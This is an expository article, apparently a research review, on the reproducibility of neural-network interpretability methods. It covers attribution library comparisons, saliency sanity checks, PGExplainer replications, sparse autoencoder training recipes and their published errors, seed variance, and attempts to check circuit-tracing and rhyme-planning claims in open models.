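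LRP usually needs several rules for one network. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), who introduced Zennit in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, call assigning a rule to every layer the biggest challenge in implementing such methods. One combination built into Zennit uses one rule for the first convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, another for later convolutional layers, and a third for dense layers, which connect every unit to every unit in the layer below. In their own example, on photographs of skin lesions, Koenen and Wright used a different rule for convolutional layers, the α-β rule with α = 1.5, although both approaches are LRP.

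The rules may also require rewriting the network first. A batch normalisation layer rescales and shifts activations to make training easier. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so software can fold the layer into a neighbouring layer's weights and bias without changing the network's output. Anders and colleagues call this kind of rewriting canonization, and explain that some LRP rules cannot always be applied properly to consecutive linear layers until those layers are merged. Zennit can merge them temporarily while it computes the scores.

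Suppose a normalisation layer adds 1 to the output of the unit in the last example, raising it from 2 to 3. Under the α-β rule with α = 2, treating the normalisation as a separate layer gives the two inputs scores of 8 and −4. Merging it into the unit first gives 4.5 and −3. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that canonization, which includes this kind of merging, can measurably improve attributions. A description has to include this step for others to reproduce the result, because the scores depend on how the network is written.

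### What the libraries computed

Koenen and Wright compared innsight, an R package, with five Python packages. They designed 32 small architectures, gave each 50 sets of random weights, and ran the methods on 16 random inputs for each of the 1,600 networks. They measured the average absolute difference between innsight's scores and each Python package's scores, allowing a difference of up to one millionth for rounding.

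| Method | Packages that largely matched innsight | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without multiplying by the input | All that offer it | None of note |
| Integrated gradients | Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate | The original DeepLIFT code samples the middle of each step, innsight the right end |
| DeepLIFT | Captum, original DeepLIFT code | Differences of up to 0.001 in networks with a saturating activation function |
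| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines) | Captum | The shap package treats max pooling differently |
| LRP, simple rule and a variant that stabilises the division | Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate | A few deviations in iNNvestigate, mostly numerical |
| LRP, α-β rule | Zennit | iNNvestigate treats biases differently |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. DeepLIFT compares a run on the input with a run on a baseline, and the largest value may be in a different place in each. The general idea of comparing two runs does not determine which place should get the credit.

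Koenen and Wright traced the bias problem with a network with one weight. The input is 1, the weight 1 and the bias −0.25, so the output is 0.75. With α = 1, innsight gives the input a score of 0.75, but version 2.0.2 of iNNvestigate gives it 1. They think iNNvestigate probably includes the negative bias in the positive total. It would then divide the input's contribution of 1 by 0.75 instead of by 1, which would produce that difference. The same thing happens with α = 2, where innsight gives 1.5 and iNNvestigate gives 2.

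These results are reassuring about the gradient methods and much of LRP, but the comparison was designed to favour agreement. Koenen and Wright gave each package matching parameters and set innsight to use the simple rule for average pooling, as Captum and iNNvestigate always do. They left out methods that rely on random sampling. The networks they describe have no batch normalisation, so canonization played no part. The experiment therefore tests whether the packages compute the same thing with the same settings. Users who each keep their own package's defaults should expect less agreement. Because the networks were untrained, the differences in score do not show how often a disagreement would change which features look most important in a real application.

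### Absolute values and the sanity checks

Researchers usually process attribution scores before drawing a conclusion from them. A colour image has three scores per pixel, one for each channel. If a pixel's scores are 3, −3 and 0, averaging them gives 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant in the resulting map. Averaging their absolute values instead gives 2, which makes the pixel look prominent.

The way scores are processed into a map became part of a dispute about whether attribution maps depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that barely changes cannot show much about what the network learned. Some methods clearly failed this test, but whether integrated gradients failed depended on how the scores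 were processed. Sundararajan and Taly, responding to related work by the same group, argued that the maps appeared similar because the comparison ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels whose scores the baseline forces to zero.

A four-pixel example shows how integrated gradients can both pass and fail the same randomisation test. Suppose the trained network's scores are 2, −2, 0, 0 and the randomised network's are −2, 2, 0, 0. The last two pixels are black, and so is the baseline, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and integrated gradients gives them a score of zero whatever the weights are. If the signs are kept, the two maps have a correlation of −1 and the method passes. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, so the correlation is 1 and the method fails.

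Later work questioned other parts of the test. Some of Captum's developers reported in 2021 that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, which makes maps look alike regardless of the weights. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomising from the output downwards leaves large activations in the lower layers intact, so there is a limit to how much even a good method's map should change. They also found that uninformative maps can score well. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed a version that measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after randomisation, instead of comparing two maps for similarity.

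To vary what the networks learned, Clark and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. The first classifier relied on the watermark. Its performance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

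Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of classifier, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Between the first two kinds of classifier, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image.

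The study took absolute values before averaging the colour channels, to measure general importance without favouring one class. That is reasonable for its question, but absolute values hide whether a watermark pushes the classifier towards "dog" or "cat". Signed scores might distinguish the first two classifiers better. The study also used only one type of network, a standard convolutional one.

### Reimplementing PGExplainer

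Some attribution methods have to be trained, which adds further sources of disagreement. PGExplainer explains graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It trains a second network to score how much each connection mattered to the first network's prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced the method and tested whether it could find known patterns, called motifs, that determined the graphs' labels. The paper reported accuracy gains of up to 13.0 per cent for classifying nodes and 24.7 per cent for classifying whole graphs. PGExplainer was also up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, an earlier method that works out each explanation from scratch.

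Holdijk and colleagues reimplemented PGExplainer for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which teams try to reproduce published papers. *PGExplainer*, the original code page by flyingdoog, links to their report but notes that they used different graph networks. The accuracy score depends on both the explainer and the network it explains. If that network reaches the right label without using the whole motif, an explainer that describes it correctly will score lower. The replication was therefore partly a generalisation test, and a difference from the published accuracy could come from either network.

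Training also makes the explanations vary between runs. *LogicXGNN* (2025) describes trying to use GLGExplainer, a method that combines PGExplainer's explanations of single predictions into general rules. The official code included PGExplainer's precomputed explanations but not the code that produced them, so a second team could use it on the original data but not on new data. The *LogicXGNN* team added PGExplainer's official code, tuned it themselves, and found that the quality of both methods' explanations was highly sensitive to settings and random seeds. This finding calls for caution because GLGExplainer competed with the team's own method, but its developers confirmed that they too had struggled to get consistent results, which they blamed on "high stochasticity" in training.

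In *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, Helvacioglu, Vasilcoiu and colleagues tested another graph explainer using its original open-source implementation and could not validate the first of the original paper's main claims. When a method's output varies with the random seed, a team trying to reproduce it needs the spread of results over many seeds, because a single published number may be one that the code rarely produces.

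### "Captum 0.7.0, default values"

Many researchers now use attribution methods through a library and describe the method by naming the library. PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks, includes PGExplainer, for example. The documentation page *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* lists a default learning rate of 0.003 but no default number of passes through the training data, so "default settings" would not be a full description.

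Clark and colleagues specify four of their five methods as the implementations in Captum 0.7.0 with default values. This fixes the sampling rule for the integral, the number of steps, the treatment of unusual layers and any bugs, even if Clark and colleagues didn't know about them. Anyone who can still install that version can run the same program. A reader without it has to look up the defaults, which may have changed in later versions.

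For the fifth method, LRP with the α-β rule, they name Zennit and give α and β, but no version number. Their cat-and-dog classifiers also apply batch normalisation after every convolution, and they do not say in their description of the attribution methods whether they merged it into the neighbouring layers. Merging can change the scores under the α-β rule they used, as the example with scores of 8 and 4.5 showed. They have published their source code, so a second team can look for the answer there.

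The same default value can also mean different things depending on how the data is encoded. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that 0 meant brightest instead of darkest. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained classifiers did about as well. But Captum's default baseline for integrated gradients is zero, which was a black image under the original encoding and a white one under the reversed encoding. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and the watermark's bright pixels were now close to the baseline instead of far from it. For the classifiers that had seen watermarks in training, adding one to a test image now lowered the watermark area's share of the score instead of raising it.

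Clark and colleagues read the reversal as evidence that several of the methods respond strongly to raw pixel values. The formula and the unchanged default explain at least part of the reversal for integrated gradients. The same reasoning fits the LRP variant they ran in Captum, which also reversed and behaves much like multiplying each pixel by its gradient. That reasoning does not explain the α-β rule's result, because the rule also multiplies by the input but gave the watermark area a higher share when the watermark was present. Two methods called LRP therefore gave opposite results on the same classifiers and pictures.

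## Can sparse autoencoder results be rebuilt from a prose description?

Most attribution methods work on a trained network as it stands, but researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before they can use it. Anyone rebuilding an SAE result therefore needs to know how the SAE was trained as well as what it computes. Many outside teams began with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used SAEs to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. The paper gives the equations in three lines and the training advice in several appendices.

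### The equations

For each activation vector $x$, the SAE computes a list of feature activations $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over a dataset $X$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder ($W_e$ and $b_e$) computes each feature's activation. The decoder ($W_d$ and $b_d$) multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE had 4,096 features for an MLP with 512 neurons.

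Even these lines are ambiguous. The equation sums the squared errors over all 512 numbers in the vector, but according to a note beneath it, the error is a mean over those numbers, while the penalty is a sum. If every number is off by 0.1, the summed squared error is 5.12 and the mean is 0.01. A programmer who followed the equation and copied $\lambda$ from the original code would make the penalty 512 times too weak relative to the error.

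### Choices outside the equations

Halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every decoder column also lowers the loss, because it halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each column's length at 1. Anthropic changed that constraint and much else in April 2024, in the informal research notes *Circuits Updates* (2024), and again in January 2025, in *Circuits Updates* (2025).

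| Choice | October 2023 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | PyTorch's default | Random decoder directions, copied to the encoder | Uniform random decoder, scaled copy in the encoder |
| Decoder column length | Fixed at 1 | Free, but included in the penalty | Free, but included in the penalty |
| Input scaling | No common scale | Average length $\sqrt{n}$ for vectors of $n$ numbers | As in April 2024 |
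| Features that never activate | Reset at four points in training | No special treatment | Small extra penalty for staying inactive |
| Learning rate | No gradual decrease | Falls to zero over the last 20% of training | As in April 2024 |
| Penalty strength | One value of $\lambda$ | Rises from zero over the first 5% | Rises over the whole of training |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |

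All three recipes shuffle the data so that each batch mixes activations from many texts. The 2025 recipe also replaces ReLU and the form of the penalty. Anthropic considered the new treatment of column lengths its most important change in 2024, but it had not tested every decision separately. Bricken and colleagues had said much the same of the 2023 recipe. They offered intuition and anecdotal evidence for their modifications, which arose at different times and could interact. Another team that has to change either recipe therefore cannot easily tell which changes are safe.

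Some of the written instructions were wrong. The January 2025 recipe first gave the range for the decoder's starting weights as $\pm 1/n$, which Anthropic later corrected to $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. For vectors of 512 numbers, the misprint makes the range about 23 times too small. The corrected page still gives decoder matrix dimensions that don't fit its own equation, and it recommends a penalty strength of "around 10" in one place and 20 in another. The wrong dimensions are harmless because they would make a program crash, but a program with the wrong starting weights would run without an error message.

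### Neel Nanda's replication

The best-known attempt to rebuild the 2023 result is *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic. He wrote his own training code and applied it to an open-source model, so the attempt was partly a reimplementation and partly a test of whether the result generalised.

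| | Bricken and colleagues' main run | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer, 512 ReLU neurons | One layer, 2,048 neurons with GELU, a smoother function |
| Model's training text | 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection | 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code |
| SAE features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activations used to train the SAE | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Features that never fired | 4% | None |
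| Features that fired extremely rarely | 7% | About 60% |

The main finding held up. Of the first eight ordinary features that Nanda examined, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case. The sample is small and he judged it himself, but other work supports the finding. A member of a separate team notes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that the team and Anthropic reached similar techniques in similar ways. The team's SAEs used the same weights for encoder and decoder, while Anthropic's did not.

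The share of very rare features in Nanda's replication was far from the original. Nanda suspected that his treatment of inactive features was the cause. Bricken and colleagues had given a six-step procedure for "resampling" them, which selects inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, points the inactive features towards those inputs, and gives their encoder vectors a fifth of the average length. Nanda instead gave these features new random weights. Bricken and colleagues report that their procedure works better than random weights, which supports his suspicion. But when he used the same settings on the MLP output of a two-layer model, he found few very rare features, so the choice of model or activations may also matter.

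Nanda could not store and shuffle billions of activations, so he kept a buffer of activations from 1.5 million prompts and refilled it when it was half empty. He designed the buffer around advice from the original authors, who told him it was important to keep tokens from the same prompt out of the same batch. The paper describes mixing contexts, but it was hard to tell from the text that this was the part of the procedure to preserve when he couldn't copy all of it.

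Nanda also made a mistake with the decoder columns, which should stay at length 1. Bricken and colleagues had first reset each column to that length after every training step, then found that "instead removing" the part of the gradient parallel to the column gave a slightly lower loss. A program needs both operations, although "instead" literally means that the second replaces the first. Without the reset, a column (1, 0) that moves by (0, 0.1), at right angles to itself, ends up with a length of about 1.005, and such increases accumulate over many steps. Nanda removed the parallel gradient without resetting the length, and warned that this bug might have affected his other results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) lists both operations in its account of training.

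A new finding from the replication was that the encoder vectors of nearly all the very rare features pointed in the same direction. The same direction appeared in a second SAE trained with a different random seed, which Nanda took as a sign that it was a property of the transformer. In February 2024 Anthropic proposed another explanation. Some neurons in the model are weakly active on almost every input, and the SAE subtracts $b_d$ before encoding, so these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant signal. Negative encoder weights on that signal can keep an unused feature switched off. On this account, the direction reappears because the same thing happens in every SAE trained this way, so agreement between seeds did not show that the model uses it.

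A less experienced researcher may be unable to tell why a result is poor. angsten, who also tried to replicate *Towards Monosemanticity*, describes blaming uninterpretable features on bad settings, a bug or some other shortcoming.

### What "ghost grads" meant

A feature that stops activating usually stays that way. ReLU is flat below zero, so the gradient that would change the feature's encoder weights is zero as well. In January 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a replacement for resampling called ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss:

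1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Treat every feature that has not activated for 2 million tokens as dead. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead features, using an exponential function in place of ReLU so that they receive a gradient.
3. Scale their output to half the length of the residual.
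4. Compute the squared error between the scaled output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The program treats both scaling factors as constants when it calculates gradients. The method is meant to pull dead features towards whatever the live ones are missing. Jermyn and Templeton reported that few or no features stayed dead, and that the SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. They estimated that the method roughly doubled the compute needed.

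These instructions are unusually detailed, yet outside programmers still got them wrong. *A note on ghost grads*, an unsigned technical note, was written by someone who had seen multiple implementations that seemed confused. It restates the main term as an equation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \big\lVert \gamma\, W_d f_{\text{ghost}} - (x - \hat{x}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_{\text{ghost}}$ contains the exponential activations of the dead features and $\gamma$ is the scaling factor from step 3. The note identifies one mistake, found in "a couple of" independent implementations. These implementations added the decoder bias $b_d$ to the dead features' output before comparing it with the residual, even though $\hat{x}$ already includes the bias. Suppose the bias is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 1). Leaving the scaling aside, the dead features should learn to supply (0, 1). With the bias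 added, they would have to supply (−3, 1), where the −3 only cancels the bias.

The mistake is a reasonable reading of the prose, since Step 2 of Anthropic's text describes "a second forward pass of the autoencoder", and an ordinary forward pass ends by adding the bias. The equation removes that ambiguity, but others remain. Neither account specifies whether the gradient may also flow through the residual, which would change the live features, or whether to compute the scaling factors for each activation or for a whole batch. The note's mathematical definition of a dead feature also mistakenly omits both biases that appear in its encoder equation.

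### A useful bug, then no ghost grads

In February 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its code had not followed the January description. At the start of training, a bug marked every feature as dead, so ghost grads acted on the whole SAE. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also qualified its earlier claims, saying that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. If the January results came from the faulty code, a team that followed the published steps exactly would have trained a worse SAE than Anthropic's.

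Senthooran Rajamanoharan's tests in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* suggest why the bug helped. The published version of ghost grads did worse than resampling in most of these tests. He differentiated the loss and found that the gradient on each dead feature is inversely proportional to the number of dead features, so a single dead feature would get about a thousand times the gradient that each of a thousand would get. The bug marked all features as dead, which made the gradient on each one small.

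To address the bug, Rajamanoharan multiplied the ghost term by the fraction of features that are dead. This made ghost grads competitive with resampling in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and treating all features as dead at the start no longer helped. He also had to cap the exponential function, because a supposedly dead feature occasionally fired strongly and made training diverge. His explanation of the bug is a conjecture, but it correctly predicts that treating all features as dead would stop helping after the change.

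By March, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and changed other parts of its training, and several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. It added notices to the January and February updates referring readers to the March update for its new view of ghost grads. The April recipe used neither ghost grads nor resampling, since fewer than 1 per cent of features were dead at the end of training and neither technique had lowered the loss. "Dead" in April meant inactive for 10 million samples, five times the January threshold.

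Within three months, a technique that had worked "significantly better" than its predecessor became unnecessary. Its benefit had depended on the rest of the training code, which an accurate description of the technique alone could not convey. But OpenAI researchers used a variant to prevent dead features, and Gerasimov and colleagues still trained with that kind of loss in 2026, counting a feature as dead after 20 batches without activity, or about 164,000 activations.

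### A wrong definition in the Gated SAE paper

The penalty on total activation also causes shrinkage, making features less active than an accurate reconstruction requires. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Their paper measured shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, where 1 means none. It defined $\gamma$ as the multiple of the original activation that comes closest to the reconstruction:

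$$\gamma_{\text{printed}} = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \gamma' x \rVert_2^2$$

A reader tested the paper's formula for $\gamma$ on one-dimensional vectors. If the original is 1 and the reconstruction is 0.5, $\gamma$ should be 0.5, but the formula gave $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The reader also noticed that almost any imperfect reconstruction should show shrinkage under the printed definition, and could not see why the paper's graph showed no shrinkage.

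The authors replied that the formula and the definition were both wrong. They had meant to ask how much to rescale the reconstruction to match the original:

$$\gamma_{\text{intended}} = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert_2^2$$

The printed definition of $\gamma$ was an incorrect rearrangement of the intended one. The two agree for single numbers but not in general. For an original of (1, 0) and a reconstruction of (0.5, 0.5), the printed definition gives 0.5. The intended one gives 1, because making the reconstruction longer or shorter would only take it further from the original. The accompanying formula had a separate error, a confusion between the ordinary reconstruction loss and the loss after the best rescaling. That error vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is probably why nobody had noticed it. The corrected version of the paper fixes both equations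 and redraws the graph, and its conclusion about shrinkage is unchanged.

The reader could find the problem by solving a simple case by hand, without the code or a trained SAE. Other obstacles appear only during training. When Anthropic reimplemented Gated SAEs, it had to change an auxiliary loss term that holds the decoder fixed. Holding it fixed had improved performance in the original work, but in Anthropic's version the decoder columns kept shrinking while another set of weights grew to compensate. A likely cause is that Anthropic had combined the method with its own rule that lets column lengths vary.

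### The same recipe with another seed

Even two teams with identical code and data can get different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

Features are numbered arbitrarily, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They did this separately for the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

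By that standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one MLP of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a researcher who trains one SAE will miss interpretable features that another run would find. SAEs overlapped more when they were trained for longer and less when they were larger.

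A team can unintentionally hide this variation by training all its SAEs from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this was the case for Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs. They think the shared seed probably influenced another study's success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers.

Results from 2026 are more detailed and somewhat less discouraging. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder vectors. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every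 stable one to allow for how rarely they fire.

As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Two SAEs may divide one region along different directions, just as people can describe any position on a map using either north and east or north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data but do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off near 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens.

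Feature stability depended strongly on the type of SAE. These 96 were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations, here 64, and set the rest to zero. At a similar level of sparsity, SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had 81 per cent stable features and 0.3 per cent unstable ones. But they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately, explaining 83 per cent of the variance compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAEs.

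Accurate reconstruction of activations is poor evidence that a second team has recovered the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million activations. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But for one type, a relative of TopK, only 2 per cent of the features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match. With 50 million activations, 29 per cent did.

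Even these figures may make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights, so a team using a different seed might find fewer matches. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data will converge on the same features. But the proof requires two strong conditions that more data cannot guarantee: every best solution must contain the same features, and training must approach a best solution.

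Several groups are trying to change the method so that the seed matters less. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's measure but ignores the sign of the similarity, so features that point in opposite directions can match, and its percentages are not strictly comparable with theirs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that determines the active features separately for each activation, and reports substantially better agreement between seeds on both vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the ordinary SAE but pooled features from several runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

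## Can findings made inside a closed model be checked on open ones?

Neel Nanda had no access to the one-layer transformer behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, but a similar open model was a fair substitute. A substitute is harder to find for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model whose weights Anthropic keeps private. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that Haiku plans a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Other teams have since looked for the same mechanism in open models. These checks test whether the finding generalises, so a failure may come from the model, the method or a wrong guess about a missing detail.

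### Cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's method starts with a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer but contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

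$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty, here summed over all layers.

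### From transcoder to attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Substitute the CLT's predictions for the outputs of all the MLPs. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer test model, this "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.)
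2. Run the original model on the prompt and record how far each prediction misses the true MLP output. Add these errors back as fixed quantities, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The output now matches the original model's exactly on this prompt.
3. Compute how much each active feature directly adds to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
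5. Label the remaining features, then change some of them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

In step 3, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. It contributes 1 to the target. If two other sources contribute 0.6 and −0.3, the target receives 1.3 in total and becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. Ameisen and colleagues explain correctly in words that a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. But the formula in the same sentence adds up the weights and omits the activations, so it would count the first source as 0.5.

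The match in step 2 is exact by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT works the way the model does. That evidence has to come from step 5, where Ameisen and colleagues found the effects generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it.

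### Rebuilding the tools

To help others replicate the method, Anthropic published guidance on implementing CLTs, details of the pruning, and the code for its interactive graph viewer. It did not release Haiku's weights or the CLT trained on them, which had up to 30 million features.

Several groups then built their own versions. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote the open library Circuit Tracer. EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire wrote an internal implementation to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on this work, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

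*Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes a single pipeline for finding, displaying and annotating circuits and for intervening on their features, tasks that had required several tools. Anthropic launched the Circuit Tracer library with a web interface on the site Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, offers a tutorial that replicates some of the Haiku findings on open models and runs on free hardware.

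According to the joint report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. The mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. One example that carried over is multi-step reasoning, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that the circuits for it in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude.

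Attribution graphs for addition contained features that resembled entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs, whereas earlier research had found evidence that transformers arrange numbers in a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. In many graphs, the error terms from step 2 were too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

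The replications also found that CLTs generally outperformed per-layer transcoders, which predict only one layer's output, even with the same number of parameters. Leaving the training data unshuffled had little effect on final performance, although all of Anthropic's published SAE recipes included shuffling.

All this is good evidence that other programmers can rebuild the method, but weaker evidence that the published description was enough on its own, because two of the original authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, also worked on the joint report and Circuit Tracer.

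### The claim about rhyme

Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model began the second line. The researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

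In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the line end in that word in 70 per cent of cases. This figure must be rounded or include more than one attempt per poem, since 70 per cent of 25 is 17.5. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. They suggested that the CLT may have missed some features or that Haiku may not always plan.

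If Haiku chose its rhymes only at the end of the line, an intervention several words earlier should not have changed them in this way. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They say the findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is proprietary and the method is technically complex.

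### Looking for the newline in small models

In September 2026 Jacopin, in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), published the most detailed check of the newline experiment. He used four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open CLTs. His main experiment covered seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, and separated three claims:

| Claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one token position | True in all seven combinations |
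| That position is the newline before the line | Not found; it was the final prompt token in six combinations and the token before it in the other |
| Features for the coming rhyme are active at the newline | Not found |

Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped before its last word. In one, the third line ended in "about", and the fourth broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around". At the final token, this raised the probability of "around" in Gemma 2 2B from about 5 in 100 million to 0.48. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same procedure raised another word's probability to 0.85. In the other five combinations, the injected word's probability never exceeded 0.009, too little to change what the model would normally write.

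The single spike is weak evidence of planning. In 25 of 30 trials, randomly chosen features also affected their own associated word most at the final token, though the effect was much smaller. An intervention at that token has the most direct path to the next word, whether or not the model has planned ahead.

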